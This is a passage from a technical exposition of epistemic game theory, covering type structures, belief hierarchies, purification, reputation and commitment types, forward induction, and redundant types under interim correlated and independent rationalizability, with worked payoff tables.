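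This answers the worry about freedom. A complete record of last year's election includes everyone's vote, but the record didn't make anyone vote that way. But this answer also limits what we can use the type to explain. Aumann and Brandenburger say that their approach describes what players do and believe, without claiming that they act *because* of their beliefs. Pointing out that Ann's type includes expanding doesn't explain why she expands. To explain that, we have to use the rest of her type and the assumption that she is rational.

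In Aumann's model, a player's information includes her own action, so her belief about Bob takes that action into account. This raises the puzzle of how her own choice could help her guess his. Aumann replies that she learns from the information that led her to the choice, not from the choice itself.

Dekel and Siniscalchi report an example in which this matters. Ann chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and each cell gives Ann's payoff and then Bob's:

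| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 7, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Middle | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 7 | 0, 5 | 7, 0 |

An outside observer thinks four combinations are equally likely: Top with Centre, Middle with Left, Middle with Right, and Bottom with Centre. One type of Ann occurs in the first two combinations, so she thinks Bob is equally likely to play Left or Centre. Her expected payoff is 3.5 from Top or Middle and 0 from Bottom, so Top and Middle are both rational. Every action the other types take is also rational, and all their beliefs follow from the observer's prior.

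If a player's type includes their action, Top is no longer rational for Ann. Bob plays Centre in the only combination where Ann plays Top, so if her type includes Top, she must be certain that he plays Centre. She then earns 0 from Top but would earn 2 from Middle. The only correlated equilibrium of this game is Middle with Centre, so Aumann's theorem fails here if types specify beliefs but not actions.

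Dekel and Siniscalchi add an independence condition to recover the theorem without putting actions into types. Once we know Ann's type, her action must give no further information about Bob. They relate this to free will, since a player could learn about others from her own choice only if that choice were predetermined. Aumann's version builds the condition in by assuming that Ann knows about anything that makes her action a clue to Bob's. This is plausible for a signal she received, but less so for a habit they both picked up at business school.

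### Restrictions that the model makes common belief

Putting actions into types can also add unstated assumptions. Dekel and Siniscalchi make this point about a later version of Aumann's model, from 1999, where each type has a strategy and a belief about the others' types.

One type of Ann thinks Bob will expand with probability 2/3, so she is indifferent between expanding and holding back. In an epistemic structure she can do either, but in Aumann's model her row must contain an action. If the only row with her beliefs contains "expand", it is common belief that an Ann with those beliefs expands, although rationality doesn't require it. To remove this restriction, we have to add a second type that has the same beliefs but holds back.

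Dekel and Siniscalchi are willing to make such assumptions but want them stated openly. One possibility is a "book of play", a commonly believed rule that assigns one action to each belief hierarchy. This is perhaps the most literal way to make a state of mind determine behaviour, and it conflicts with some equilibria. Suppose it is common belief that each firm thinks the other will expand with probability 2/3. Every Bob that Ann considers possible then has the same belief hierarchy, so the book assigns them all the same action. Ann should be certain what that action is, so she can't give expansion probability 2/3. Dekel and Siniscalchi apply this argument to the game of matching coins and credit it to a 2011 paper by Du. For different Bobs to act differently, they have to differ in something other than their beliefs about actions.

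### Mixed strategies as a spread of types

Harsanyi had found such a difference in 1973. In the traditional interpretation, a player using a mixed strategy randomizes, for example by rolling a die. Aumann doubted that serious people make important decisions this way. A player who randomizes in equilibrium is also indifferent between the actions, so she has no reason of her own to randomize. She does it only to keep the other players from changing their actions.

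Harsanyi's alternative, now called *purification*, gives each player's payoffs a small random disturbance that only that player knows. Suppose each firm gets an extra εx from expanding, where ε is a small positive number and x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Each firm knows its own x but not its rival's, so x is its type. If Bob expands with probability p, Ann gains from expanding when

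2(1 − p) − p + εx > 0

or, rearranging, when x > (3p − 2)/ε. No firm randomizes. Firms with a high x expand and those with a low x hold back. If both firms use the same cutoff, the probability that x is above it must equal p, which gives

p = (2 + ε)/(3 + 2ε)

With ε = 0.1, each firm expands with probability about 0.656. This probability is the share of the firm's types that expand, since no type randomizes. With ε = 0.01, it is about 0.666, and as ε shrinks to zero it approaches 2/3, the probability of expanding in the mixed equilibrium of the original game.

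Here we can tell the action from the type only if we also know the equilibrium cutoff. A firm with x = −0.1 expands in this equilibrium but would hold back if it were certain that its rival would expand. Purification explains how definite choices can look random from outside. It explains less convincingly why a particular firm expands, because as ε shrinks, the decision depends on a payoff difference too small for anyone to care about.

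Aumann extended the idea by leaving out the disturbances. Each player knows what they will do, and the probabilities describe only the other players' uncertainty about it. Harsanyi's version also explains where that uncertainty comes from.

### Types defined by a strategy

A *commitment type* follows a fixed strategy regardless of the ordinary player's payoffs. Economists introduced such types to explain how reputation works. The standard example is a chain store facing a series of local rivals.

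In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, a rival who stays out earns 0 and leaves the chain with a profit of a. A rival who enters earns b if the chain accepts the competition and b − 1 if it starts a price war. The chain gets 0 if it accepts and −1 if it fights. Let a = 2 and b = 1/2, and suppose Ann owns a chain with shops in two towns. A different rival in each town decides in turn whether to enter.

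An ordinary Ann won't fight in the second town, because there is no later rival to deter. The second rival knows this and enters whatever happened in the first town. Fighting in the first town is therefore pointless too, so both rivals enter. The same reasoning works backwards through any number of towns. Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because we would expect a few early price wars to deter later rivals.

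Now suppose there is a 30% chance that Ann is a type that always fights. With only one town, the rival would still enter, because its expected payoff would be 0.7 × 1/2 − 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.2. With two towns, an ordinary Ann may want to imitate the fighting type in the first. If an ordinary Ann never fought there, a price war would convince the second rival that she was the fighting type. The second rival would then stay out, so she would gain −1 + 2 = 1 by fighting. If an ordinary Ann always fought in the first town, a price war would leave the second rival's estimate at 30%. That rival would enter, and she would have lost 1 without deterring it.

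In equilibrium, an ordinary Ann responds to entry in the first town by fighting with probability 3/7. By Bayes' rule, the second rival's estimate after seeing a price war is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 1/2

which makes entering and staying out equally good. If the second rival then stays out half the time, an ordinary Ann expects −1 + 1/2 × 2 = 0 from fighting, the same as from accepting. The first rival faces a price war with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, expects −0.1 from entering, and stays out. Each additional town halves the chance of a fighting type that is needed to keep the first rival out. With ten towns, anything above 1 in 1,024 is enough.

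The fighting type's strategy determines what it does. The ordinary type's behaviour depends on how many towns remain and on what the rivals believe. It also depends on the fighting type, even in the 70% of cases where there is no fighting type.

### Is a commitment type just a player with unusual payoffs?

We could get the same result with a type that enjoys price wars. The lecture slides *Chain store paradox* give the tough chain a payoff of 0 from fighting and −1 from accepting, so it fights because it prefers to.

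We can turn any commitment type into an ordinary maximizer by assigning it a disastrous payoff for every departure from its strategy. Harsanyi used the same device for unavailable moves. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies a game where defecting in every round is the only Nash equilibrium, although people in experiments often cooperate. Its abstract attributes the cooperation to possible uncertainty about players' "options, motivation or behavior". With suitable payoffs, we could describe all three as uncertainty about motivation.

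However, the two descriptions can lead to different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose a regulator fines the chain 2 for each price war. In the last town, the tough chain from the slides now gets −2 from fighting and −1 from accepting, so it accepts. A commitment type still fights. If the last rival thinks Ann is tough with 60% probability, it enters if "tough" describes her payoffs and stays out if it means she is committed to fighting. We could give the commitment type payoffs so extreme that no fine would change its choice, but those payoffs would only restate its strategy. To predict the effect of the fine, we need to know whether Ann responds to incentives, and we may not be able to tell that from her past price wars.

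A commitment type's beliefs also make no difference to what it does. Kwon (2019), in *Behavioral Players in a Game*, compares such types to automata and distinguishes them from people who maximize something but misjudge themselves. Suppose Bob tends to put off hard work but gives probability 0 to having this tendency, while Ann is certain he has it. Bob may know what Ann thinks and still disagree. Kwon shows that private information can't produce this disagreement from a common prior. To model Bob, we need his beliefs as well as a rule for his behaviour.

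In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. This is some evidence that people act as if their partner might be an unusual type. Ordinary players can be led to cooperate just by suspecting that their partner is an automaton, even if no player is one.

Research on multi-agent systems in artificial intelligence uses types as hypotheses about behaviour. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) treat a type as a "blackbox" program that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each action. Their *stochastic Bayesian game* adds a changing environment to Harsanyi's model. An agent starts with a list of possible types for the others, updates their probabilities as it watches the others act,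 and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Its predictions eventually become accurate if the others' types are fixed, the true types are on the list and every listed type starts with a positive probability. Even then, it may never learn which type it faces if two types behave alike from some point on. If the true behaviour is missing from the list, this guarantee no longer applies. For example, if the list contains only "always expand" and "always hold back" and the rival alternates, two rounds rule out both types and the agent can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs. Albrecht and colleagues find conditions under which the agent can still complete its task with incorrect types. They also give a statistical test that the agent can run during the interaction to check whether a hypothesis fits the observed behaviour.

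## Is a type only a mathematical device?

A commitment type specifies what a player will do. Dekel and Siniscalchi use types to specify much less. In their view types "are not real-world objects", and Bob-high, a row in a modeller's table, is only a compact way of writing down a belief hierarchy. Bob's hierarchy is real, because we could in principle learn it from his bets.

Under this view, any assumption about types must also make sense as an assumption about hierarchies. If two types have the same hierarchy, no assumption may hold for one and fail for the other. Dekel and Siniscalchi accept that this rule would be wrong for types that represent hard information, such as the result of a study, but they don't use types that way.

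The rule affects how Dekel and Siniscalchi define a common prior. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have only one action each, so they have nothing to disagree about. Ann and Bob have one type each. Carol has two, Carol-1 and Carol-2, with the same hierarchy. Ann is certain that Carol is Carol-1, and Bob is certain that she is Carol-2. On the usual definition there is no common prior, because it would have to give Carol-2 probability zero to match Ann's belief and Carol-1 probability zero to match Bob's. But Ann and Bob differ only over a label. Dekel and Siniscalchi therefore ask whether the players' hierarchies could have come from *some* type structure with a common prior. In this example, they could have.

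### The same beliefs in other notations

If types are only notation, we should be able to write the same beliefs in another notation without losing anything. Bach and Perea (2023), in *Structure-preserving transformations of epistemic models*, give procedures for converting states into types and types into states, in a setting where a state also records what the players do. With the actions renamed, their example has three states:

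| State | Ann's action | Bob's action | Ann's prior | Bob's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expands | Holds back | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Expands | Expands | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Holds back | Expands | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Ann can't tell state 1 from state 2, and Bob can't tell state 2 from state 3. As in Bonanno's conversion, each group of states that a player can't tell apart becomes a type. States 1 and 2 have a total prior probability of 0.7, so Ann's type for that group gives state 1 probability 0.2/0.7 = 2/7.

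| Type | Belief about the other's action and type |
|---|---|
| Ann-12 | 2/7 on (holds back, Bob-1), 5/7 on (expands, Bob-23) |
| Ann-3 | Certain of (expands, Bob-23) |
| Bob-1 | Certain of (expands, Ann-12) |
| Bob-23 | Certain of (holds back, Ann-3) |

Bach and Perea prove that conversion in either direction preserves every belief hierarchy. It also preserves a common prior if the definition for types includes the independence condition from the previous section.

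Converting a model to types discards the players' own actions. In the expansion game of the previous section, expanding earned 2 if the rival held back and −1 if the rival expanded. Ann-12 therefore expects 2/7 × 2 − 5/7 × 1 = −1/7 from expanding, but she makes the mistake of expanding anyway in states 1 and 2. The table of types still shows that Bob-1 expects this mistake, but not that Ann makes it. Converting a model and then converting it back may also produce a different model, unless we first remove superfluous states and types.

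To find superfluous types, we need to know when two types have the same hierarchy, and comparing their rows isn't enough. Suppose a modeller splits Ann-high and Bob-high from the original demand example into two versions each. Bob-high-1 puts probability 3/4 on high demand with Ann-high-1, while Bob-high-2 puts the same probability on high demand with Ann-high-2. Ann's two versions differ in the same way in their beliefs about Bob's. Bob's two versions therefore have different rows, but whether they have different hierarchies depends on whether Ann's two versions do, which in turn depends on whether Bob's do.

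Perea and Kets (2016), in *When Do Types Induce the Same Belief Hierarchy?*, avoid this circle by sorting types as Kets does for types of limited depth, but without limiting the number of rounds. In the example, the first round separates the "high" types from the "low" types by their beliefs about demand. In the second, both versions of Bob-high assign probability 3/4 to demand being high and Ann's type being in the "high" group, so they stay together. Ann's versions also stay together, and no later round can separate them. Perea and Kets prove that two types share a hierarchy exactly when this procedure never separates them. Their method also tests whether one type structure contains every hierarchy in another. It detects cases that an older test misses because the older test requires a match even on distinctions that don't affect anyone's hierarchy.

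We can also replace the table with sentences. In Zhou (2014), in *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces*, the basic expression L_r(φ) means that a player gives the statement φ probability at least r. With a superscript for the player, Bob-high satisfies

L^Bob_3/4(demand is high) and L^Bob_1/4(demand is not high)

which together fix his probability at exactly 3/4. He also satisfies L^Bob_3/4(L^Ann_1(demand is high)), since he gives probability 3/4 to Ann's being certain of high demand. Zhou supplies axioms for reasoning with such sentences, including one by which players are certain of their own degrees of belief, and proves that every sentence true in all Harsanyi type spaces follows from them. One of the rules needs infinitely many premises: if a statement implies that Bob's probability is at least s for every s below r, it implies that his probability is at least r. Heifetz and Philippe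 Mongin in 2001 and Meier in 2012 also studied how such languages relate to type spaces. Dekel and Siniscalchi say they use types because economists are more familiar with them, which is what we would expect if the choice is one of notation.

However, Zhou proves that no sentence about probabilities alone is equivalent to "Ann *knows* that demand is high", even though the players' beliefs determine what they know in the models Zhou studies. The translation therefore supports the device reading for types that represent beliefs, but it doesn't establish that a type must represent only beliefs.

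### Analysis without types

Battigalli, Corrao and Sanna (2020) drop types in *Epistemic game theory without types structures* and argue that doing so is "both possible and fruitful". Each state in their framework specifies what the players do and their full belief hierarchies, which may be incoherent.

They illustrate this with a game of trust in which Bob may feel guilty. Ann can keep $1 or let Bob decide. If he decides, he can share, so that each gets $2, or take $4 and leave her nothing. Bob's utility is

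π_Bob − θ · max{0, E(π_Ann) − π_Ann}

where π stands for a monetary payoff, E(π_Ann) is what Ann initially expected to get, and θ measures how much Bob dislikes disappointing her. He doesn't know what Ann expected, so he needs a belief about her belief.

If Ann is rational and lets Bob decide, she must expect at least $1. If he takes the money, she is disappointed by at least $1, so taking is worth at most 4 − θ to him, while sharing is worth 2. If it is common knowledge that θ is above 2, he shares, and Ann trusts him if she follows this reasoning. If it is common knowledge that θ is below 1, he takes the money even if he is certain that she expected $2, because 4 − 2θ is more than 2. Expecting this, Ann keeps her dollar. The argument uses Ann's expectation and Bob's belief about it, but no types.

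Type structures also make it common belief that everyone's beliefs are coherent, although models that use them usually let players act irrationally in some states. Battigalli and colleagues question this assumption because they regard coherence as one part of rationality and see no conceptual reason to guarantee it when the rest of rationality can fail. Allowing incoherent hierarchies also simplifies their proofs for games in which payoffs depend on beliefs, because a player's lower-order and higher-order beliefs can then vary separately. Battigalli and colleagues don't claim that such games require their approach.

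### What common belief in rationality implies

If we can do without types, it shouldn't matter which ones a modeller puts in the table. But a basic theorem about rationality shows that it can. Let R be the event that every player is rational, and B(E) the event that every player is certain of E. Rationality and common belief in rationality is then

R ∩ B(R) ∩ B(B(R)) ∩ …

The theorem also uses the idea of a *best-reply set*, a set of actions for each player in which every action is a best reply to some belief about the others' actions in the set. The set is *full* if we can choose those beliefs so that all their other best replies are in the set too. As Dekel and Siniscalchi state it, crediting Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) and Tan and Werlang (1988), the theorem has three parts:

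- In any epistemic type structure, the actions consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality form a full best-reply set.
- In a complete type structure, they are exactly the rationalizable actions.
- For every full best-reply set, some finite type structure yields exactly that set.

Dekel and Siniscalchi give an example in which Ann chooses Top, Middle or Bottom and Bob chooses Left, Centre or Right. The following payoffs, Ann's first, fit the best replies they describe:

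| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Bottom is worse for Ann than Top whatever Bob does, so we delete it. Right was worth choosing only if Ann might play Bottom, so it goes next. The rationalizable actions are {Top, Middle} for Ann and {Left, Centre} for Bob. The type structure has four types:

| Type | Belief |
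|---|---|
| Ann-1 | 1/2 on (Left, Bob-1), 1/2 on (Centre, Bob-1) |
| Ann-2 | Certain of (Left, Bob-1) |
| Bob-1 | Certain of (Top, Ann-1) |
| Bob-2 | 1/2 on (Middle, Ann-1), 1/2 on (Bottom, Ann-2) |

Ann-1 expects 2 from Top and 1.5 from Middle, so she plays Top. Ann-2 expects 3 from Middle and 2 from Top, so she plays Middle. Left and Centre are equally good for Bob-1. All three types are certain that the other player is rational, certain that the other player is certain of this, and so on at every level. Bob-2 is not certain that Ann is rational, because he expects Ann-1 to play Middle and Ann-2 to play Bottom, and both would be mistakes. Without Bob-2, the types' best actions are {Top, Middle} × {Left, Centre}, the same as the rationalizable actions.

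If we delete Ann-2 and Bob-2, the remaining rows still form a type structure because they refer only to each other, and Ann-1 and Bob-1 keep the same hierarchies. But the prediction becomes {Top} × {Left, Centre}, which excludes Middle even though it is still a reasonable choice for someone who is certain that Bob will play Left.

### What the missing rows assume

Middle disappears because the smaller table makes it common belief that Ann thinks Left and Centre equally likely. This claim about Ann might be false. The view that types are only a mathematical device can accommodate it, since it is also a claim about belief hierarchies. Even if a single type is only a label, a list of types limits which beliefs the players can have.

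We can check whether the labels affect predicted behaviour by comparing structures that contain the same hierarchies but have different types. De Vito (2022), in *Invariance and hierarchy-equivalence*, reports that rationality and common belief in rationality has the same implications for behaviour in all such structures. Friedenberg and Keisler had already proved a result of this kind for finite structures. So the prediction in the example changed because a hierarchy was missing, and adding a second copy of Ann-1 would not have changed it.

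Dekel and Siniscalchi state such a restriction explicitly, using a method that Battigalli and Siniscalchi proposed in 2003. For each player i, the modeller chooses a set Δ_i of permitted beliefs about the others' actions, then deletes every action that isn't a best reply to a permitted belief about the remaining actions. If we permit Ann only the belief that Left and Centre are equally likely, and don't restrict Bob, the procedure gives {Top} × {Left, Centre} without a type structure.

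Restricting the types can also be useful. *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2020) builds type structures around a level-k model's assumption about level-0 players. It also defines a "complete" version, where this assumption is the only restriction on the players' hierarchies.

With common belief in rationality, a modeller who forgets that the table of types is too small may miss some rationalizable actions, but every action predicted will be rationalizable. This is because adding types can add actions to the prediction but never remove any. A modeller who doesn't know which restrictions hold can combine the predictions from all possible type structures to get the set of rationalizable actions.

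### Type structures as context

This reassurance depends on everyone choosing at once. When players move in turn, one may make a surprising move that another has to interpret. In *forward induction*, players try to explain such a move as a rational choice before they treat it as a mistake. The list of types then matters more, because it determines which explanations are available.

*Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) uses the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option. Bob can stay at home, which we suppose is worth 2 to him. If he goes out, he and Ann each choose between two venues without consulting each other. If they choose the same venue, the one who prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If they choose different venues, both get nothing.

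The usual argument favours Bob. He would rather stay at home than go to Ann's favourite, which earns him at most 1. If Ann sees that he has gone out, she should therefore conclude that he is heading for his own favourite and meet him there. Bob can predict this, so he goes out.

Battigalli and Friedenberg then suppose that the players live in a society with a "lady's choice" convention. Everyone expects Ann to go to her favourite, and this is common belief, so a rational Bob stays at home. If he goes out anyway, Ann can't explain it by supposing he expects her at his favourite, because nobody in this society would expect that. She may decide that he is irrational and on his way to *her* favourite, in which case she should go there, so staying at home is now consistent with forward induction.

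Battigalli and Friedenberg represent the convention with a type structure in which every type of Bob is certain that Ann will choose her favourite. They treat this structure as part of the description of the situation, along with the rules and the payoffs. On this view, we can learn something about the players' society from which types are missing. Friedenberg and Meier (2017), in *The Context of the Game*, similarly consider players who rule out hierarchies that the analyst still thinks possible, so the players' type structure is only part of the analyst's.

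The formal version relies on *strong belief*. Ann strongly believes an event if she is certain of it at every point in the game where it could still be true. Battigalli and Friedenberg characterize the strategies consistent with rationality and common strong belief in rationality, across all type structures, and find three possible predictions for this game:

| What Bob does | Where Ann would go if he went out |
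|---|---|
| Stays at home | Her favourite |
| Stays at home | Either venue |
| Goes out to his favourite | His favourite |

A complete type structure gives the last row, where Bob goes out. A smaller structure can therefore predict something that the complete one excludes, which can't happen with ordinary common belief in rationality. An analyst who knows nothing about the context and combines all three predictions can rule out only that Bob goes to Ann's favourite.

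The following example seems to threaten the view that a type is only a mathematical device. Ann is certain that Bob will stay at home, but if he goes out, she becomes certain that he is heading for her favourite. At first, the type space contains no type of Bob for whom going out is rational. Under the convention, Ann then strongly believes that Bob is rational, because this places no restriction on what she believes if he goes out. Now suppose we add a type of Bob who expects her at his favourite. Going out is rational for this type, so Ann has overlooked a rational explanation and no longer strongly believes that Bob is rational, even though her belief hierarchy is the same as before.

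Dekel and Siniscalchi answer that "Ann strongly believes that Bob is rational" is too loose a description. In a small type structure, she strongly believes that Bob is rational *and has one of the listed hierarchies*. Adding a type changes this statement, so it isn't surprising that her attitude changes too. Since the full statement mentions only strategies and hierarchies, we could still in principle test it with bets.

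They also point out that we can represent the convention in a structure that contains every hierarchy. If C_i is the event that player i's beliefs respect the convention, we replace strong belief in rationality with strong belief in rationality and the convention together:

R_i ∩ C_i ∩ SB_i(R_-i ∩ C_-i)

Here SB_i stands for player i's strong belief, and further levels follow the same pattern. The explicit version gives the same predictions as the smaller structure, so the two sides agree about the mathematics and differ over where to record the convention. The explicit version makes it easier to see which belief Ann gives up when Bob surprises her. She could stop believing that he is rational or stop believing that he shares the convention. The small type structure leaves out every type of Bob that doesn't share the convention, so there she can only stop believing that he is rational.

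### The same problem with weak dominance

A similar problem arises even when the players choose complete plans at the start. A plan is *weakly dominated* if another plan never does worse and sometimes does better. *Iterated admissibility* repeatedly deletes such plans. In the venue game, it first deletes Bob's plan to go to Ann's favourite. Ann's plan to go there is now weakly dominated, because going to Bob's favourite earns her 1 instead of 0 if Bob goes out and makes no difference if he doesn't. Once that plan is deleted too, Bob goes out because he earns 3 instead of 2, as in the usual forward-induction argument.

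Ann has a reason to make that comparison only if she allows for the possibility that Bob goes out, even when she is practically certain that he won't. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler modelled this in 2008 by giving each type a list of probability distributions. A player compares plans using the first distribution and uses later ones only to break ties. Ann's first distribution can make her certain that Bob stays at home, while a later one gives the probabilities of where he would go if he went out. Whether she has to treat his favourite place as more likely depends on whether the type structure contains a type of Bob with a good reason to go there.

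Catonini and De Vito (2021) derive iterated admissibility from caution, rationality and a suitable form of common belief in both, but only in a type structure rich enough to contain the others. In an arbitrary structure, the same assumptions lead to what Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler call a *self-admissible set*. One such set has Bob staying at home while Ann plans to go to her favourite, since neither plan is weakly dominated in the whole game or against the other player's plan alone. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler also interpret a small type structure as context, where the possible types reflect the players' experience before the game.

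De Vito proves that type structures with the same hierarchies always lead to the same behaviour under the kind of belief that Catonini and De Vito use, as they do under ordinary common belief in rationality. De Vito conjectures that this is also true of strong belief, but doesn't prove it.

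## Do two types with the same beliefs count as one?

The type structures just compared gave players beliefs about what the others would do. Ordinary Bayesian games leave those beliefs out. Two models of such a game can contain the same belief hierarchies and still lead to different predictions. Whether this is a fault depends on whether a type is a label for a hierarchy or a piece of information.

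On the information reading, a type is *hard information*, a signal the player has received. Dekel and Siniscalchi give the example of a study of an object's value before an auction. Two different results could lead a bidder to the same estimate, and even to the same hierarchy of beliefs about the value, but the bidder still knows which result the study produced.

*Interactive Epistemology and Solution Concepts for Games with Asymmetric Information* (Battigalli, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2008) represents a player's private information, such as satellite photographs of land for sale or expert reports on an object, as a pair (θ_i, ξ_i), where θ_i affects payoffs and ξ_i does not. ξ_i can still matter in the game, because player i may act on it and the other players may think it is correlated with something that does affect payoffs.

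Two types of a player are *redundant* if they have the same belief hierarchy. The name suggests that merging them loses nothing.

### An oil well and a stamped map

Dekel and Siniscalchi give a small game in which merging redundant types changes the prediction. We can add a story to it. Oil lies under either the left or the right half of a field, with equal chances. Ann decides whether to invest in a well, and at the same time Bob decides which half to drill. He can't drill without her money. The table shows Ann's payoff and then Bob's:

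| | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann invests, and the oil is on the left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann invests, and the oil is on the right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ann keeps her money | 1/4, 0 | 1/4, 0 |

Suppose Ann and Bob have one type each, and it is common belief that the two halves are equally likely. If Bob chooses left with probability p wherever the oil is, Ann's expected payoff from investing is 1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − p) = 1/2 for every p. This is more than 1/4, so she invests.

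Now suppose Bob has a map of the field with a red or blue stamp on it. Ann hasn't seen the map, but she is sure the stamp is red if the oil is on the left and blue if it is on the right. Bob thinks the colour means nothing.

| Type | Belief about the oil and the other's type |
|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 on (left, Bob-red), 1/2 on (right, Bob-blue) |
| Bob-red | 1/2 on (left, Ann), 1/2 on (right, Ann) |
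| Bob-blue | 1/2 on (left, Ann), 1/2 on (right, Ann) |

It is still common belief that the two halves are equally likely. Bob's types are therefore redundant, and all the hierarchies are the same as before. But Ann can now expect Bob-red to choose right and Bob-blue to choose left. In that case he always misses the oil, so investing earns her 0 and she should keep her money.

Rationality doesn't rule this out, because the two halves are equally good for Bob whichever stamp he sees. Ann could also expect Bob-red to choose left and Bob-blue to choose right, in which case investing would earn her 1. So the stamp makes both of her actions reasonable, even though it doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the oil at any level.

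Ann and Bob disagree about what the stamp means, so this model has no common prior. Ely and Pęski (2006), in *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability*, give an example with a common prior. In effect, Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and the payoff state is positive if the coins match and negative if they don't. Neither player learns anything about the state from their own coin alone.

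Each player then chooses *a*, *b* or *c*. Choosing *c* always earns 0. If neither chooses *c*, they both earn 1 for choosing the same letter in the positive state or different letters in the negative state, and both lose 10 otherwise. A player who chooses *a* or *b* when the other chooses *c* also loses 10.

Without the coins, each player has one type, so Bob's choice can't depend on the state. Against any mixture of *a* and *b*, choosing either one would earn Ann 1 half the time and lose her 10 half the time, an average of −4.5, so both players choose *c*. In one Bayesian Nash equilibrium with the coins, both choose *a* after heads and *b* after tails. Their choices then match exactly when the state is positive, so they earn 1 every time.

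All the coin types have the same belief hierarchy, so the universal type space H* represents them with a single type per player, and in this game that type has to choose *c*. Moving to H* therefore removes a coin that raised each player's payoff by 1. Ely and Pęski also describe a game where, in an equilibrium of the model with coins, players choose actions that aren't rationalizable for any type in H*.

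### Two versions of rationalizability

Game theorists use two definitions of a rationalizable action in a Bayesian game, and they treat redundant types differently. Both delete actions in rounds, as in the demand example, and type t_i keeps an action a_i only if it maximizes

Σ π_i(t_i)(θ, t_-i) · σ_-i(a_-i) · u_i(θ, a_i, a_-i)

for some conjecture σ_-i that gives weight only to actions the others' types have not yet lost. The sum runs over θ, t_-i and a_-i. The definitions differ in what the conjecture can depend on:

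- In *interim independent rationalizability*, it depends only on the others' types: σ_-i: T_-i → Δ(A_-i).
- In *interim correlated rationalizability*, it can also depend on the payoff state: σ_-i: Θ × T_-i → Δ(A_-i).

Under the independent version, Ann must invest if Bob has one type, but she can invest or not if he has two. Under the correlated version, she can invest or not in both models, because even if Bob has only one type, she can expect him to choose right when the oil is on the left and left when it is on the right.

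The opening demand example used the correlated version, but the independent one would have given the same answer. Battigalli and colleagues prove that the two versions coincide whenever the players' combined information determines the payoff state, as it does when Ann sees demand. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007) add in *Interim correlated rationalizability* that they coincide whenever the correlated version leaves only one outcome. They also coincide in games with strategic complementarities, where a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others.

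### The case for allowing correlation

Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris proposed interim correlated rationalizability because it doesn't depend on how the modeller writes down the types. They proved that two types with the same belief hierarchy have the same interim correlated rationalizable actions, even if they come from different type spaces.

The proof goes level by level. In the first round, a conjecture can link the others' actions to the state in any way, so the actions a type keeps depend only on its first-order belief. In the second round, they depend on its beliefs about the state and the actions the others have kept. Those actions depend on the others' first-order beliefs, so the type's second-order belief determines the result. Each further round uses one more level of the hierarchy.

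According to Dekel and colleagues, Ann can believe that Bob's choice is correlated with the location of the oil even though he has no information about it, because the correlation is in her beliefs and needn't exist in the world. They see no reason why her uncertainty about what will make Bob choose one half over the other must be completely independent of her uncertainty about the oil. For example, she might think he will choose the half with easier road access, and suspect that the flatter ground there is related to the geology.

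Dekel and colleagues extend Aumann's argument about three-player games by treating nature as another player. In Aumann's argument, player 3's prediction about player 1 can depend on what player 3 thinks player 2 will do, even if players 1 and 2 act separately.

They also show that allowing correlation can have surprising consequences. Suppose Ann and Bob can each bet on which of two equally likely states is true. If both bet, the loser pays the winner 3. Placing a bet costs 1, whether or not the other player bets. If Bob's decision is independent of the state, Ann expects to lose 1 by betting, however likely he is to bet. So nobody bets under the independent version.

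Under the correlated version, Ann can expect Bob to bet exactly when she would win. She then expects 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2 from betting. Bob can likewise expect Ann to bet exactly when he would win, so both may bet, even though they agree about the odds and betting always costs them money as a pair. But if a player who bets alone loses 4 instead of 1, Ann can expect −1 at best, and Dekel and colleagues report that no type derived from a common prior would bet.

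A compromise would let Ann believe that Bob's choice is correlated with other players' choices, but not with the state. Dekel and colleagues object that its predictions would depend on bystanders. Suppose we add Carol, who knows the state but whose action affects nobody's payoff. Ann can then expect Bob's bet to match Carol's action, and Carol's action to match the state, so betting becomes reasonable again. The analyst would have to list everyone who might know something about the state, including people with no part in the bet.

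Dekel and colleagues prove that the interim correlated rationalizable actions are exactly those consistent with common belief in rationality and in the type space. The independent version also requires common belief that nobody expects correlation beyond what the types provide. Predicting that Ann will invest in the oil game therefore relies on more than her rationality and her beliefs about the oil.

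### Adding the stamp to the model

We can also describe the missing information explicitly. In the oil game, the basic uncertainty X contained only "left" and "right". If we include the colour of the stamp, X has four elements, and the beliefs become:

| Type | Belief about the oil and the stamp |
|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 on (left, red), 1/2 on (right, blue) |
| Bob-red | 1/2 on (left, red), 1/2 on (right, red) |
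| Bob-blue | 1/2 on (left, blue), 1/2 on (right, blue) |

Bob's types are no longer redundant, because one is certain that the stamp is red and the other that it is blue. If we ignore the colour and add up the probabilities for each half of the field, we get the original beliefs back.

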